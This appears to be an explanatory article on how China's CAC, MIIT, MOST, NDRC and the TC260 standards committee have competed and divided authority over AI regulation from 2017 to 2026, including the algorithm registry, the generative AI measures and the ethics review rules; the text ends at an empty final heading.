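# Bureaucratic rivalry in Chinese AI governance: the CAC, MIIT, MOST and the standards bodies

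## The agencies and their first AI rules, 2017 to 2022

China has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) and, as of November 2026, no comprehensive AI law. Several state and Communist Party bodies write the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and telecoms, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research. All three have issued documents on overlapping AI subjects since 2017. Some analysts see the overlap as agencies competing for influence, in line with "fragmented authoritarianism", a theory from the 1980s that Chinese policy below the top leadership emerges from bargaining. Others see specialists dividing up the work, or ministries carrying out what the Party leadership has already decided.

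Outsiders have little direct evidence either way. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has traced the early rules in detail and mostly describes competition, but he warns in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that turf wars are very hard to understand from abroad and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The published rules are more reliable evidence because they list the agencies that signed them and the powers each one holds.

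### What each agency controls

The CAC began as a regulator of online content. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an article from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces it to an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up within the propaganda system in May 2011. More than 20 agencies, including the State Tobacco Monopoly Bureau, had taken part in running the Chinese internet since 1994. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the CAC as in many ways a response to the resulting tensions. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its powers to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion.

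The CAC is a state regulator that makes rules, grants licences and punishes companies. It is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body of senior leaders that sets internet policy across agencies. Officially it is one institution with "two nameplates", one for the state and one for the Party. The two sides merged in 2014, when the commission was still a "leading small group" chaired by Xi Jinping. In 2018 the Party's Central Committee raised the group to a commission, and the State Council listed the CAC among the institutions directly under the Central Committee. Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC director who signed the AI rules of 2021 and 2022, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

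This status means that the CAC, unlike most administrative agencies, does not publish its budget or internal structure, and DigiChina found it unclear whether a company could sue the central agency. The status also gives the CAC more direct access to the top leadership than most ministries have. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs the commission, which in Sheehan's view gives the CAC "a quite direct line to real power". The ministries answer to Party commissions too, so the CAC's advantage is one of degree.

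MIIT is a State Council ministry, and the vice premier who oversees it, Zhang Guoqing, sits on the Party's Politburo. The ministry is responsible for telecoms, industrial uses of AI and the technical standards of the industries under it. Subordinate bodies do much of its AI work. The most important is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests and certifies products.

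MOST directs research strategy, helps fund major national projects and runs the general system of research ethics review. It too was an ordinary ministry under the State Council until a reorganisation in 2023 changed its status.

This account of what each agency stands to gain from a larger AI role is partly inference. AI gives the CAC a way into parts of the economy that a content regulator would otherwise have no reason to enter. MIIT could make CAICT's tests a condition of doing business. MOST stands to lose more than the others if AI policy shifts from research to what companies may sell, because its money and expertise are in research.

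### The kinds of rule

Chinese agencies govern AI through several instruments that differ greatly in force. The State Council plan ranks highest after laws passed by the national legislature. It sets goals and assigns tasks to ministries, steering officials and money but placing few direct duties on companies.

Binding duties come mostly from departmental rules, which have legal force under China's Legislation Law and can carry penalties. Rules that several agencies issue together are called joint rules. The CAC's double identity complicates the legal status of its rules. Some statutes mention CAC provisions where they would normally mention departmental rules, and DigiChina raises the possibility that the CAC's rules belong to another category. In practice, companies comply with them.

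Opinions, notices, principles and ethical norms have less legal force than binding rules. Courts cannot enforce an administrative agency's opinions or notices, but these documents show companies what regulators want and often come before a binding rule on the same subject.

Technical standards can establish what a vague rule means in practice. The 2022 rules on synthetic media, for example, required providers to watermark their output, and a 2023 technical standard specified how to do it. National standards apply across industries and come from a committee under the Standardization Administration of China, while sector standards each cover one industry and come from the responsible ministry, which for much of the technology industry is MIIT.

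### How to read a joint rule

A joint rule lists its issuing agencies in order, with the lead agency first. The lead agency writes the draft and usually coordinates enforcement. The official text of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*) shows this difference in rank. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the rules at its own executive meeting on 16 November 2021, and the three other signatories agreed to them.

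*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the steps before that point. One of the CAC's bureaus writes a text, often with outside lawyers and engineers. The text goes to the other CAC bureaus, then to the other ministries, and the CAC publishes a draft for comment, often under its own name alone. The ministries then see the revised text, and some sign the final version. A co-signer lends the rule its inspectors and legal powers, and in return gets a chance to add its own clauses.

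Analysts therefore treat signatures as evidence of influence. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the order of signatures also matters to the agencies themselves. They say an agency's influence depends partly on its place in that order and partly on whether it coordinates implementation, and that these rankings determine budgets and promotions. That would give officials a personal reason to compete for a higher place. Singer and Sheehan give no example of a budget or promotion that was affected, so their claim is best read as an informed report of how officials think.

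### MOST's plan and the CAC's way in, 2017 to 2020

National AI policy started as research policy. On 20 July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017), which aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030 and included a loose timetable for regulation. Sheehan judges that MOST was probably the plan's main author, and it certainly led the implementation. The ministry set up advisory committees and steered funds to basic research and applications. The CAC played only a marginal part. In December 2017 MIIT issued its own action plan for the AI industry, covering 2018 to 2020, and DigiChina's *Translation* notes its concrete metrics for measuring progress. The split between MOST's long-term planning and MIIT's near-term industrial targets is at least as consistent with a division of labour as with rivalry.

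MOST also acted first on AI ethics. In June 2019 an expert committee attached to the ministry published eight non-binding governance principles, including respect for privacy and "agile governance".

The CAC's involvement in AI began with news apps. ByteDance, which later made TikTok, had a news app called Toutiao that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder said that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief. The Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, immediately attacked the idea, and did so again in September 2017 with three articles on consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC and the National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, separately summoned Toutiao's representatives. The CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator, "not to be outdone" as Sheehan puts it,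 permanently banned another ByteDance app. This episode looks more like open rivalry than any other in these years, though two regulators responding to the same signal from the Party press might have behaved in much the same way.

The CAC had power over content but little technical knowledge, so it drew on expertise from MIIT's side of the government. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that CAICT leads in practice, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The CAICT-led committee studied recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI). It drafted a pledge for companies to sign and technical requirements for news recommendation. By 2020 the requirements had become a certification scheme. In late 2019 the CAC also issued two rules that touched on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in vague terms.

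In December 2020 the Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of subjects for internet legislation up to 2025. Sheehan credits the CAC, which by then had made itself the leading regulator of both and had pressed the issues with more senior officials. But the list was also an instruction from the Party leadership. Outsiders cannot tell how much the CAC shaped that instruction, so it is unclear whether the agency or the leadership was driving policy.

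### The CAC's algorithm rules, 2021 and 2022

Between August 2021 and November 2022 the CAC led three documents that together made it China's main AI regulator.

| Document | Signed | Force | Signatories, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year road map for governing algorithms | 17 September 2021 | Non-binding opinions | CAC; Central Propaganda Department; Ministry of Education; MOST; MIIT; Ministry of Public Security; Ministry of Culture and Tourism; State Administration for Market Regulation; National Radio and Television Administration |
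| Recommendation algorithm rules | 31 December 2021 | Binding from 1 March 2022 | CAC; MIIT; Ministry of Public Security; State Administration for Market Regulation |
| Deep synthesis rules | 25 November 2022 | Binding from 10 January 2023 | CAC; MIIT; Ministry of Public Security |

In the table, the order of signatures below the first name hardly changes. MIIT always signs ahead of the Ministry of Public Security, which signs ahead of the market regulator wherever both appear. Because the order stays the same while the subject changes, it looks more like protocol than a ranking of influence on each rule. MOST signed the road map one place above MIIT, yet it was absent from the binding rules a little over three months later. Leading a rule or being absent from it is therefore better evidence of an agency's influence than signing fourth or fifth.

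The road map set out plans to build a system for governing algorithms within about three years. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), one clause has the CAC set up a long-term mechanism for joint action with the other departments. The plans also included security assessments and a filing system for algorithms. Companies were to set up their own ethics reviews, a requirement highlighted in Xinhua's official English report, *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021).

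The recommendation algorithm rules made part of this mandatory. They cover systems that rank, filter or personalise what people see online, and systems that assign work to delivery riders. Providers must promote "mainstream" values and let users switch personalised recommendations off. They may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination. Fines under the rules' own penalty clauses are small, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

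The CAC had published the draft alone in August 2021. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), the final version added three more authorities as signatories and a new Article 15, which forbids using algorithms for monopolistic conduct or unfair competition. Both DigiChina and Sheehan connect the article with the addition of the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust authority, as a co-signer. Neither has a document that proves the connection, but the timing fits, and competition law is that agency's responsibility, not the CAC's. Article 15 is the best example in these rules of an agency getting a clause in exchange for its signature.

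Other clauses had nothing to do with bargaining between ministries. Article 20 protects workers whose pay and schedules are set by algorithms. Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that it came from public anger over a September 2020 magazine article on the dangers delivery riders faced.

The rules also divide powers among the agencies, and the CAC kept a large share. Article 3 makes it responsible for "overall coordination", while the telecoms, police and market authorities supervise "on the basis of their respective duties". The agencies share responsibility for grading algorithms by risk and carrying out security assessments, but only the CAC and its local branches run the filing system.

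That system, usually known in English as the algorithm registry, turned out to be the most lasting part of the rules. It applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, a provider must report the type of algorithm, its use and the results of a security self-assessment. The CAC or its provincial branch then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the provider must display. The public sees a short description, while the CAC sees much more, including the datasets behind the algorithm and whether they contain biometric data.

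On paper, companies only had to register their algorithms, not obtain a licence for them. The bureau that later became MIIT had run the first registries for Chinese websites, and the CAC started its own only in 2019, with a registry for blockchain services. Adopting the other agency's tool for algorithms gave the CAC a regular flow of information about the companies it regulates, but it was not yet well equipped to use that information. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a meeting at which CAC officials showed little grasp of the technical details, so ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms in metaphors.

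The deep synthesis rules extended the system to AI that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. The technology company Tencent had promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a gentler alternative to "deepfake". Providers must label such content, check both users' inputs and the AI's outputs, and file with the same registry, as must companies that supply the underlying technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) again adopted the text, and MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security again approved it, according to the order issuing the *Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services* (2022). The market regulator did not sign this time, and MOST was again absent.

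Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls the CAC a "hub" in this process. The CAC drew on experts from think tanks under MIIT and MOST to write the drafts, then brought in other agencies as signatories to win their support and strengthen enforcement. Sheehan also gives a reason other than rivalry for MOST's absence: a research ministry is not well suited to regulating online content.

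### Three approaches in competition

Sheehan (2022) compared China's approaches to AI governance in *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored* at the start of 2022, just after the recommendation rules were finished. The CAC wrote binding rules for online algorithms and was mainly concerned with public opinion.

CAICT was developing ways to measure AI systems. In July 2021 it and a research lab at the online retailer JD published China's first white paper on "trustworthy AI", a term that covers technical qualities such as robustness, lack of bias and the ability to explain a result. That November CAICT and the industry alliance issued their first certificates, for facial recognition systems. Sheehan thought that such certificates might advance research or might decay into "bureaucratic rent seeking", where an office profits from granting approvals. He also noted that MIIT's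 leadership had not yet published its own policy document on trustworthy AI, so CAICT's work did not prove that the ministry supported it.

MOST relied on self-supervision. Its draft guidelines of July 2021 asked universities, laboratories and companies to form internal ethics committees, and its expert committee added ethical norms for AI in September. Sheehan judged this the lightest approach and out of step with the government's crackdown on technology companies at the time.

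Sheehan expected the CAC to come out ahead because its approach was the most mature and suited the political mood, and because it had the most bureaucratic weight. But he did not think it could manage alone. The CAC's rules required companies to explain how their algorithms worked, and the tools for judging those explanations would probably come from CAICT. Many practical problems would surface first in the company ethics committees that MOST was promoting. Sheehan also found traces of the other agencies' approaches in the CAC's own road map, which includes trustworthy algorithms and company ethics reviews. He thought MIIT and MOST had probably asked for these additions.

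The binding rules partly support this last point. Article 7 of the recommendation algorithm rules requires providers to have a system for technology ethics review, which is MOST's idea, although MOST did not sign the rules and has no named part in enforcing them. An agency can evidently influence rules outside its authority, so signatures alone are an incomplete measure of its success. MOST's lack of a named enforcement role also shows why an agency might still want to sign.

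The forecast held for the rest of 2022 for rules on companies' online services. MOST had more success in its own field. In March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the final version of MOST's ethics guidelines, which listed AI, medicine and the life sciences as the three fields of special concern. This gave the guidelines a higher rank than anything the CAC had signed on algorithms. Sheehan had also thought influence might shift towards MIIT once regulation moved from news feeds to self-driving cars and medical AI, where an internet regulator has less claim to lead.

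## Generative AI rules and the government reorganisation, 2023 to early 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the CAC signed the deep synthesis rules. Those rules covered AI-generated text, but the CAC had written them with deepfakes in mind, and labelling a chatbot's answers does little to stop them being false or politically unwelcome. Sheehan also notes that the rules applied only to services provided over the internet. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft on generative AI under its own name. Three months later seven agencies issued a much milder final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services.

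The economy was weak in those months. Singer and Sheehan put growth in 2022 at 3.1 percent and youth unemployment in June 2023 at 21.3 percent. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and new American export controls threatened their supply of advanced chips. A strict rule would have done more economic harm in 2023 than in 2021.

### The April draft and the July rule

The table compares the draft measures with the final text. The draft is from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), which has the Chinese and English, and the final text is from *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

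| Subject | April draft (CAC alone) | July final version (seven agencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | The same, with an explicit exemption for companies, universities and others that do not offer a service to the public |
| Accuracy of outputs | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
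| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take "effective measures" to improve data on the same points |
| Bad outputs | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every provider, before launch | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
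| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, then suspension |

The changes to the accuracy requirements mattered most to developers. The draft required a level of accuracy that no company could have guaranteed, because large language models learn from text collected across the internet, much of it false, and sometimes produce false statements themselves. The final version requires providers to make a reasonable effort. The legal scholar Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a move from strict liability towards a negligence-based standard.

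The change in scope was smaller than it looks in English. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applies to research, development and use as well as to public services. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that the Chinese text covers all of these only when they involve providing a service to the public. If they are right, a laboratory with no public product was never covered, and the July exemption mainly clarified this. The exemption still helped companies that wanted to use a model internally or sell one to other businesses.

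Removing the fine also changed the penalties less than it might seem. Under both versions, regulators first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The draft's fine would have applied only to cases that no other law covered.

The final version also dropped a clause requiring users to give their real identities. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, took this to mean that people could use the services anonymously. That is doubtful, because the clause only repeated a duty under the Cybersecurity Law, and the deep synthesis rules, which cover most of the same services, also have a real-name requirement.

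Some requirements became stricter. Providers now had to sign service agreements with registered users. During an inspection, they had to explain their training data and algorithms and give technical help, whereas the draft had asked for descriptions. The final rules kept the ban on content that conflicts with "core socialist values".

The final version also names the CAC less often than the draft. The draft named it, or the cyberspace authorities in general, in the clauses on security assessments, extra requirements for training data, requests for information, users' complaints and penalties. In all five places the final version refers instead to the "relevant departments" or to existing state provisions. A new Article 16 requires eight kinds of authority to manage generative AI "based on their respective duties": those of the seven signatories, plus the press and publication authorities.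 This gave the other agencies a legal basis for supervising generative AI. The CAC is still listed first, and it kept the power to have non-compliant foreign services blocked and the algorithm filing system, which every important chatbot has to go through.

### Who softened the draft

The signatories of the final version are the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration. Neither the NDRC nor MOST had signed the CAC's earlier binding rules.

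There is fairly good evidence that scholars and companies influenced the text. Chinese academics held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and Singer and Sheehan find many of these suggestions in the final version. Seven scholars suggested limiting security assessments to services that can sway public opinion, which Article 17 does. Singer and Sheehan also report that Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for changes.

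Even here, the evidence of influence is mostly that the changes matched what people had asked for. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, write only that several changes "appear" to come from industry and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other companies, along with research institutes affiliated with authorities such as MIIT. An institute under MIIT may have been giving its own technical opinion or its ministry's, so it is hard to separate outside advice from pressure by another ministry.

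The case that other ministries forced the CAC to retreat rests on inference. Zhang writes that the final version "appears to be" a compromise after intense negotiations, and that the supporters of AI development had gained the upper hand. She describes MOST, MIIT and the NDRC as counterweights to the CAC because all three have a mission to promote the industry. She also notes that the final version cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which MOST oversees, among its legal bases. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also mentions "bureaucratic wrangling" over the rule. Neither account identifies a clause that a particular ministry demanded.

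The agencies had time for such negotiations. Comments closed on 10 May, the CAC approved the text internally on 23 May, and the seven agencies issued it jointly on 10 July. The ministries may have spent the nearly seven weeks after the CAC's approval bargaining, or just collecting signatures.

The increase from one signatory to seven is weak evidence by itself that the CAC lost ground. The CAC had also published its earlier drafts alone and added signatories later. MOST did the same with its ethics review measures, which it published as a draft in April 2023 and issued with nine other bodies that autumn, and nobody takes that as a defeat for MOST.

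The instruction to soften the draft may also have come from the leadership. On 12 July, the day before the rule came out, Premier Li Qiang met representatives of the large internet companies and encouraged them, and the NDRC endorsed some of their technology projects. Jia and Wang connect the rule with this effort to reassure business. If the leadership had already decided to support the technology companies, the CAC would have had to relax its draft whatever the other ministries wanted.

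### The NDRC as coordinator

Before 2023 the NDRC's work on AI was mainly planning computing infrastructure, including a programme to process data from eastern China in the country's west. It has great influence over public funding, and officials regard it as a "super ministry". According to Sheehan, the leadership reconsidered its balance between control and development after ChatGPT appeared, and "apparently" gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries.

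The government never announced the NDRC's coordinating role. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from several agencies, but he could not confirm it. He does not know how the coordination works or how effective it is. No public document sets out the NDRC's powers over the CAC or any ministry in AI policy.

The visible evidence is indirect. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has signed important AI rules in second place. Singer and Sheehan treat this as a challenge to the CAC's dominance, but the position may again reflect protocol, since the five agencies below the NDRC keep their relative order from the 2021 road map. The fact that the NDRC now signs at all is stronger evidence than its position.

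Singer and Sheehan also describe a wider requirement to assess new regulations for their economic effects, especially on business confidence. The NDRC's role in AI grew as it tried to establish these assessments across government. They would give an economic planner a reason to comment on an AI rule without any special mandate for AI. The NDRC received a public assignment only later, when it was put in charge of carrying out AI+, the State Council's 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy. That assignment supports the reports of a coordinating role but does not show what the NDRC did in the spring of 2023.

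### The reorganisation of 2023

In March 2023, a month before the CAC's draft, the Party and the state announced institutional reforms, two of which affected AI policy.

The first change revived the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, and made MOST its office. Like the CAC, MOST now had both a state role and a Party role. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, became the commission's chair, and the minister of science and technology became the director of its office.

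In exchange, MOST gave up peripheral tasks such as agricultural science, and Zhang reports that some of its divisions and its authority to manage certain funds went to other departments. The aim was for the ministry to make policy and do less of the work itself. People in China have described the new MOST to Sheehan as the country's version of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president.

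In mid-2023, Sheehan expected the change to strengthen MOST in AI governance, and Zhang judged that it raised the ministry's bureaucratic status. In 2026, however, Sheehan found that MOST had been less involved in domestic regulation since the reform. MOST had obtained a Party status similar to the CAC's and a chair from the very top of the Party, yet it did not become a stronger regulator. This suggests that Party status may not fully explain the CAC's power. An agency's responsibilities seem to matter at least as much as whom it reports to.

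The second reform created the National Data Administration under the NDRC. Its task is to get more economic use out of data, for instance by building data infrastructure. The CAC had led data policy until then, but mainly by restricting what companies could do with data. Sheehan writes that the new body took some of the CAC's power over data. Its first director came from the CAC, which he thinks may have been a political compromise.

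This is the CAC's clearest loss of authority in the period. The central leadership made the decision, and outsiders do not know whether the NDRC lobbied for it. The appointment of a CAC official could be a concession to the agency, as Sheehan suggests, or the official may have been chosen for knowing the subject.

### MOST's ethics review measures

MOST also completed a major rule in 2023, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2025). The measures are dated 7 September and took effect on 1 December. They apply to research and development in all fields and turn the general ethics guidelines of 2022 into a procedure.

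Ten bodies issued them:

- MOST
- the Ministry of Education
- MIIT
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
- the National Health Commission
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the China Association for Science and Technology
- the Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission

Neither the CAC nor the NDRC is among them.

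Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work in fields such as AI, medicine and the life sciences must form an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may form one. A committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the field, people with a background in ethics or law, and people from outside the organisation. An organisation whose committee does not meet the requirements must hire another committee in writing.

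Before a project starts, its leader assesses the ethical risks and applies to the committee if the project falls under the measures. The application includes the research plan, the sources of funding and data, and an emergency plan. For work with data and algorithms, the committee checks compliance with data security and privacy rules. It also checks whether the system's design and use are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether users' rights are adequately protected. At least five members must attend, and approval requires two-thirds of those present. The committee normally decides within 30 days and reviews the project again at least once a year.

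Projects on a special list need a second review, which the translation calls "expert reconsideration" and which amounts to a re-examination organised by government. Three of the list's seven entries concern AI directly or could involve it:

- systems that merge humans and computers and strongly affect a person's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness
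- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

After the organisation's own committee approves such a project, the organisation applies to the provincial authority or to the national ministry for its industry. That authority appoints at least five experts, none of them from the organisation's committee. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The authority generally replies within 30 days, and the committee then makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

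An organisation has 30 days to register a new committee on a national platform run by MOST, and 30 days after approval to register each project from the special list. It also files an annual report by 31 March.

The measures prohibit forging documents, starting work without approval and going beyond what the committee approved, but the sanctions are vague. The measures set no fines, and the authority with jurisdiction applies whatever penalties other laws provide. Organisations are expected to investigate their own staff first. If the organisation itself or its leadership is under suspicion, its supervising department investigates, or the provincial science authority if it has none.

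The entry on public opinion extends MOST's system into the CAC's remit, because it closely resembles the test that decides which services must file their algorithms. A company developing a chatbot could therefore need an ethics review and a second review by a government panel during development, then a security assessment and a CAC filing before launch. The measures waive the second review where the state already has an approval procedure that includes ethical requirements. They do not mention the CAC's filing, which is formally a registration, so it is unclear whether it counts as such a procedure.

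The two procedures overlap, but they apply at different stages, and one covers the conduct of research while the other covers a product's output to the public. A planned division of labour could produce the same arrangement. The case for planning would be stronger if the CAC had signed the measures or if they set out how the two reviews fit together.

MOST also kept less control over its system than the CAC has over filing. It gives overall guidance, publishes the special list, runs the platform and interprets the measures. Other ministries and the provinces organise the expert panels and supervise their own fields. Article 54 lets a ministry's special rules take precedence if they are consistent with the spirit of the measures. This provision left room for the separate AI ethics measures of 2026.

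### How TC260 turned the rule into a test

The Interim Measures require a security assessment from providers that can influence public opinion, but they do not define what counts as passing. At first, companies and regulators settled this case by case. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials accepted a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made registration work more like licensing. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect.

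TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards behind the CAC's rules, and it wrote the criteria for assessing generative AI services. Between May and July 2023, before the generative AI rule was final, it published plans for 48 standards, three of them on generative AI. It released a draft of its basic security requirements for generative AI services in October and the final version in early 2024. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, later replaced them.

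The October draft shows how the test works. It sets limits on both the training data and the model's answers:

| What the provider checks | Threshold in the October 2023 draft |
|---|---|
| Each training dataset | Less than 4 percent objectionable content |
| Answers to sensitive prompts, on subjects such as ideology, politics, race and gender | More than 90 percent acceptable |
| Refusals to answer sensitive prompts | A set limit on the share a model may refuse |

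Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on three datasets and inspects 1,000 items from each, a sample size chosen only for illustration. It finds 10 objectionable items in the first dataset, 39 in the second and 45 in the third. The first two pass, at 1 and 3.9 percent. The third fails at 4.5 percent, even though the average for all three is about 3.1 percent, because the limit applies to each dataset separately. The company has to clean the third dataset or leave it out.

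The company then puts 1,000 sensitive prompts to the finished chatbot and has people judge the answers, at least 901 of which must be acceptable. The limit on refusals stops the company from passing the easiest way, by training the chatbot to decline every political question. The model therefore has to answer most sensitive questions in a way the authorities accept.

These percentages come from the October draft and are not necessarily the thresholds in the 2024 requirements or in GB/T 45654. They show how the approach had changed since April, when the CAC demanded accurate data and true outputs without exception. In July the seven agencies asked for "effective measures". The October draft tolerated some failure but gave regulators a number to hold companies to. Singer and Sheehan call TC260's documents highly burdensome, though clearer for developers than what came before.

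The standard also returned some influence to the CAC. The CAC had to share the July rule with six other agencies, but it directs the committee that decided what the rule meant in practice, and the test was tied to the CAC's own filing system. An agency that concedes influence in the text of a regulation can recover some of it in the technical details, where fewer ministries are involved.

On MIIT's side, CAICT had also introduced industry standards for assessing generative AI products by June 2023, drafted with more than 40 organisations including Baidu and SenseTime. In September the industry alliance that CAICT leads set up a committee on AI safety and security. Its head, Shi Lin of CAICT, had earlier run the committee that helped the CAC understand recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Given that history, the new committee could have become a competitor to TC260 or another source of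 expertise for the CAC.

Companies had a strong reason to put TC260's test first because the CAC could delay their filings. The agency's teams also audited models, especially their answers to politically sensitive questions. By Singer and Sheehan's count, providers filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

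## Ethics review, standards and the planned AI law, mid-2024 to December 2026

MOST's 2023 ethics measures let other ministries write special rules for their own fields, and MIIT did so for AI. It published a draft in August 2025 and issued the final trial version with nine other bodies in spring 2026. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, dates the adoption to 20 March, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ministry announced the measures on 3 April. MIIT, which had been listed third among the signatories of MOST's measures, now led the ethics rule that matters most to AI developers.

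### Who signed the AI ethics measures

The table lists the signatories in order. The draft list comes from CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final list comes from *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, published by SESEC, a European standardisation project in China.

| Place | Draft, August 2025 | Final version, spring 2026 |
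|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIIT | MIIT |
| 2 | CAC, under its Party name | NDRC |
| 3 | NDRC | Ministry of Education |
| 4 | MOST | MOST |
| 5 | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| 6 | Ministry of Culture and Tourism | National Health Commission |
| 7 | National Health Commission | People's Bank of China |
| 8 | People's Bank of China | CAC, under its state name |
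| 9 | National Financial Regulatory Administration | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 10 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China Association for Science and Technology |
| 11 | China Association for Science and Technology | |

The CAC probably fell from second place to eighth because it signed under a different name, not because it was demoted. Party bodies customarily sign ahead of ministries, and the draft lists the CAC by its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. In the final version it signed as a state agency, after the ministries and the central bank. The other bodies on both lists all kept their relative order. It is unclear why the CAC changed names, though it also uses its state name on its own binding rules.

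The CAC's signature matters more, because it had not signed MOST's 2023 measures. Two changes from the draft also suit the CAC's interests. The final version adds privacy protection to the subjects that ethics committees must examine. The draft referred violations only to the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, and the final version adds the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, all of which the CAC has a main role in enforcing. The CAC may have asked for both changes, but anyone commenting on the draft could have done the same.

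### How the measures divide power

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published an unofficial English text of the final measures in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Article 29 makes MOST responsible for coordinating and guiding research ethics supervision nationwide, and makes MIIT, together with other departments, responsible for AI ethics governance. It does not specify what happens if the two ministries disagree.

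Under Article 21, MIIT and MOST draw up the list of high-risk activities together, with input from other departments. MOST previously held this power alone and published the 2023 list itself. The new list's three entries closely match the AI-related entries on MOST's list, including the one on models that can sway public opinion.

Under Article 30, organisations still register their committees and high-risk projects on MOST's platform, and MOST shares the information with other departments. Article 36 gives MIIT, with other departments, the power to interpret the measures, which is useful because they do not define terms such as "ability to influence public opinion". MOST held this power under the 2023 measures.

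Each provincial government decides which of its departments handles AI ethics review, so a company might deal with science officials in one province and industry officials in another.

The August 2025 draft already contained all these provisions and divided duties in almost the same way, so more than seven months of consultation and revision changed them little. If the agencies bargained over the provisions, they did so before the draft came out. With the 2023 generative AI rule, by contrast, the other agencies gained a larger role between the draft and the final text.

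MIIT also controls much of the implementation. In May 2026 it launched a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists its tasks, including refining provincial review rules, exploring service centres that review projects for other organisations, and turning experience into technical standards.

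The CAC meanwhile kept its lead on online services. On 10 April, it and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. On 8 May, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents, which the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes. MOST did not sign the guidelines, although they cover technical development as well as safety.

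### What a chatbot developer has to do

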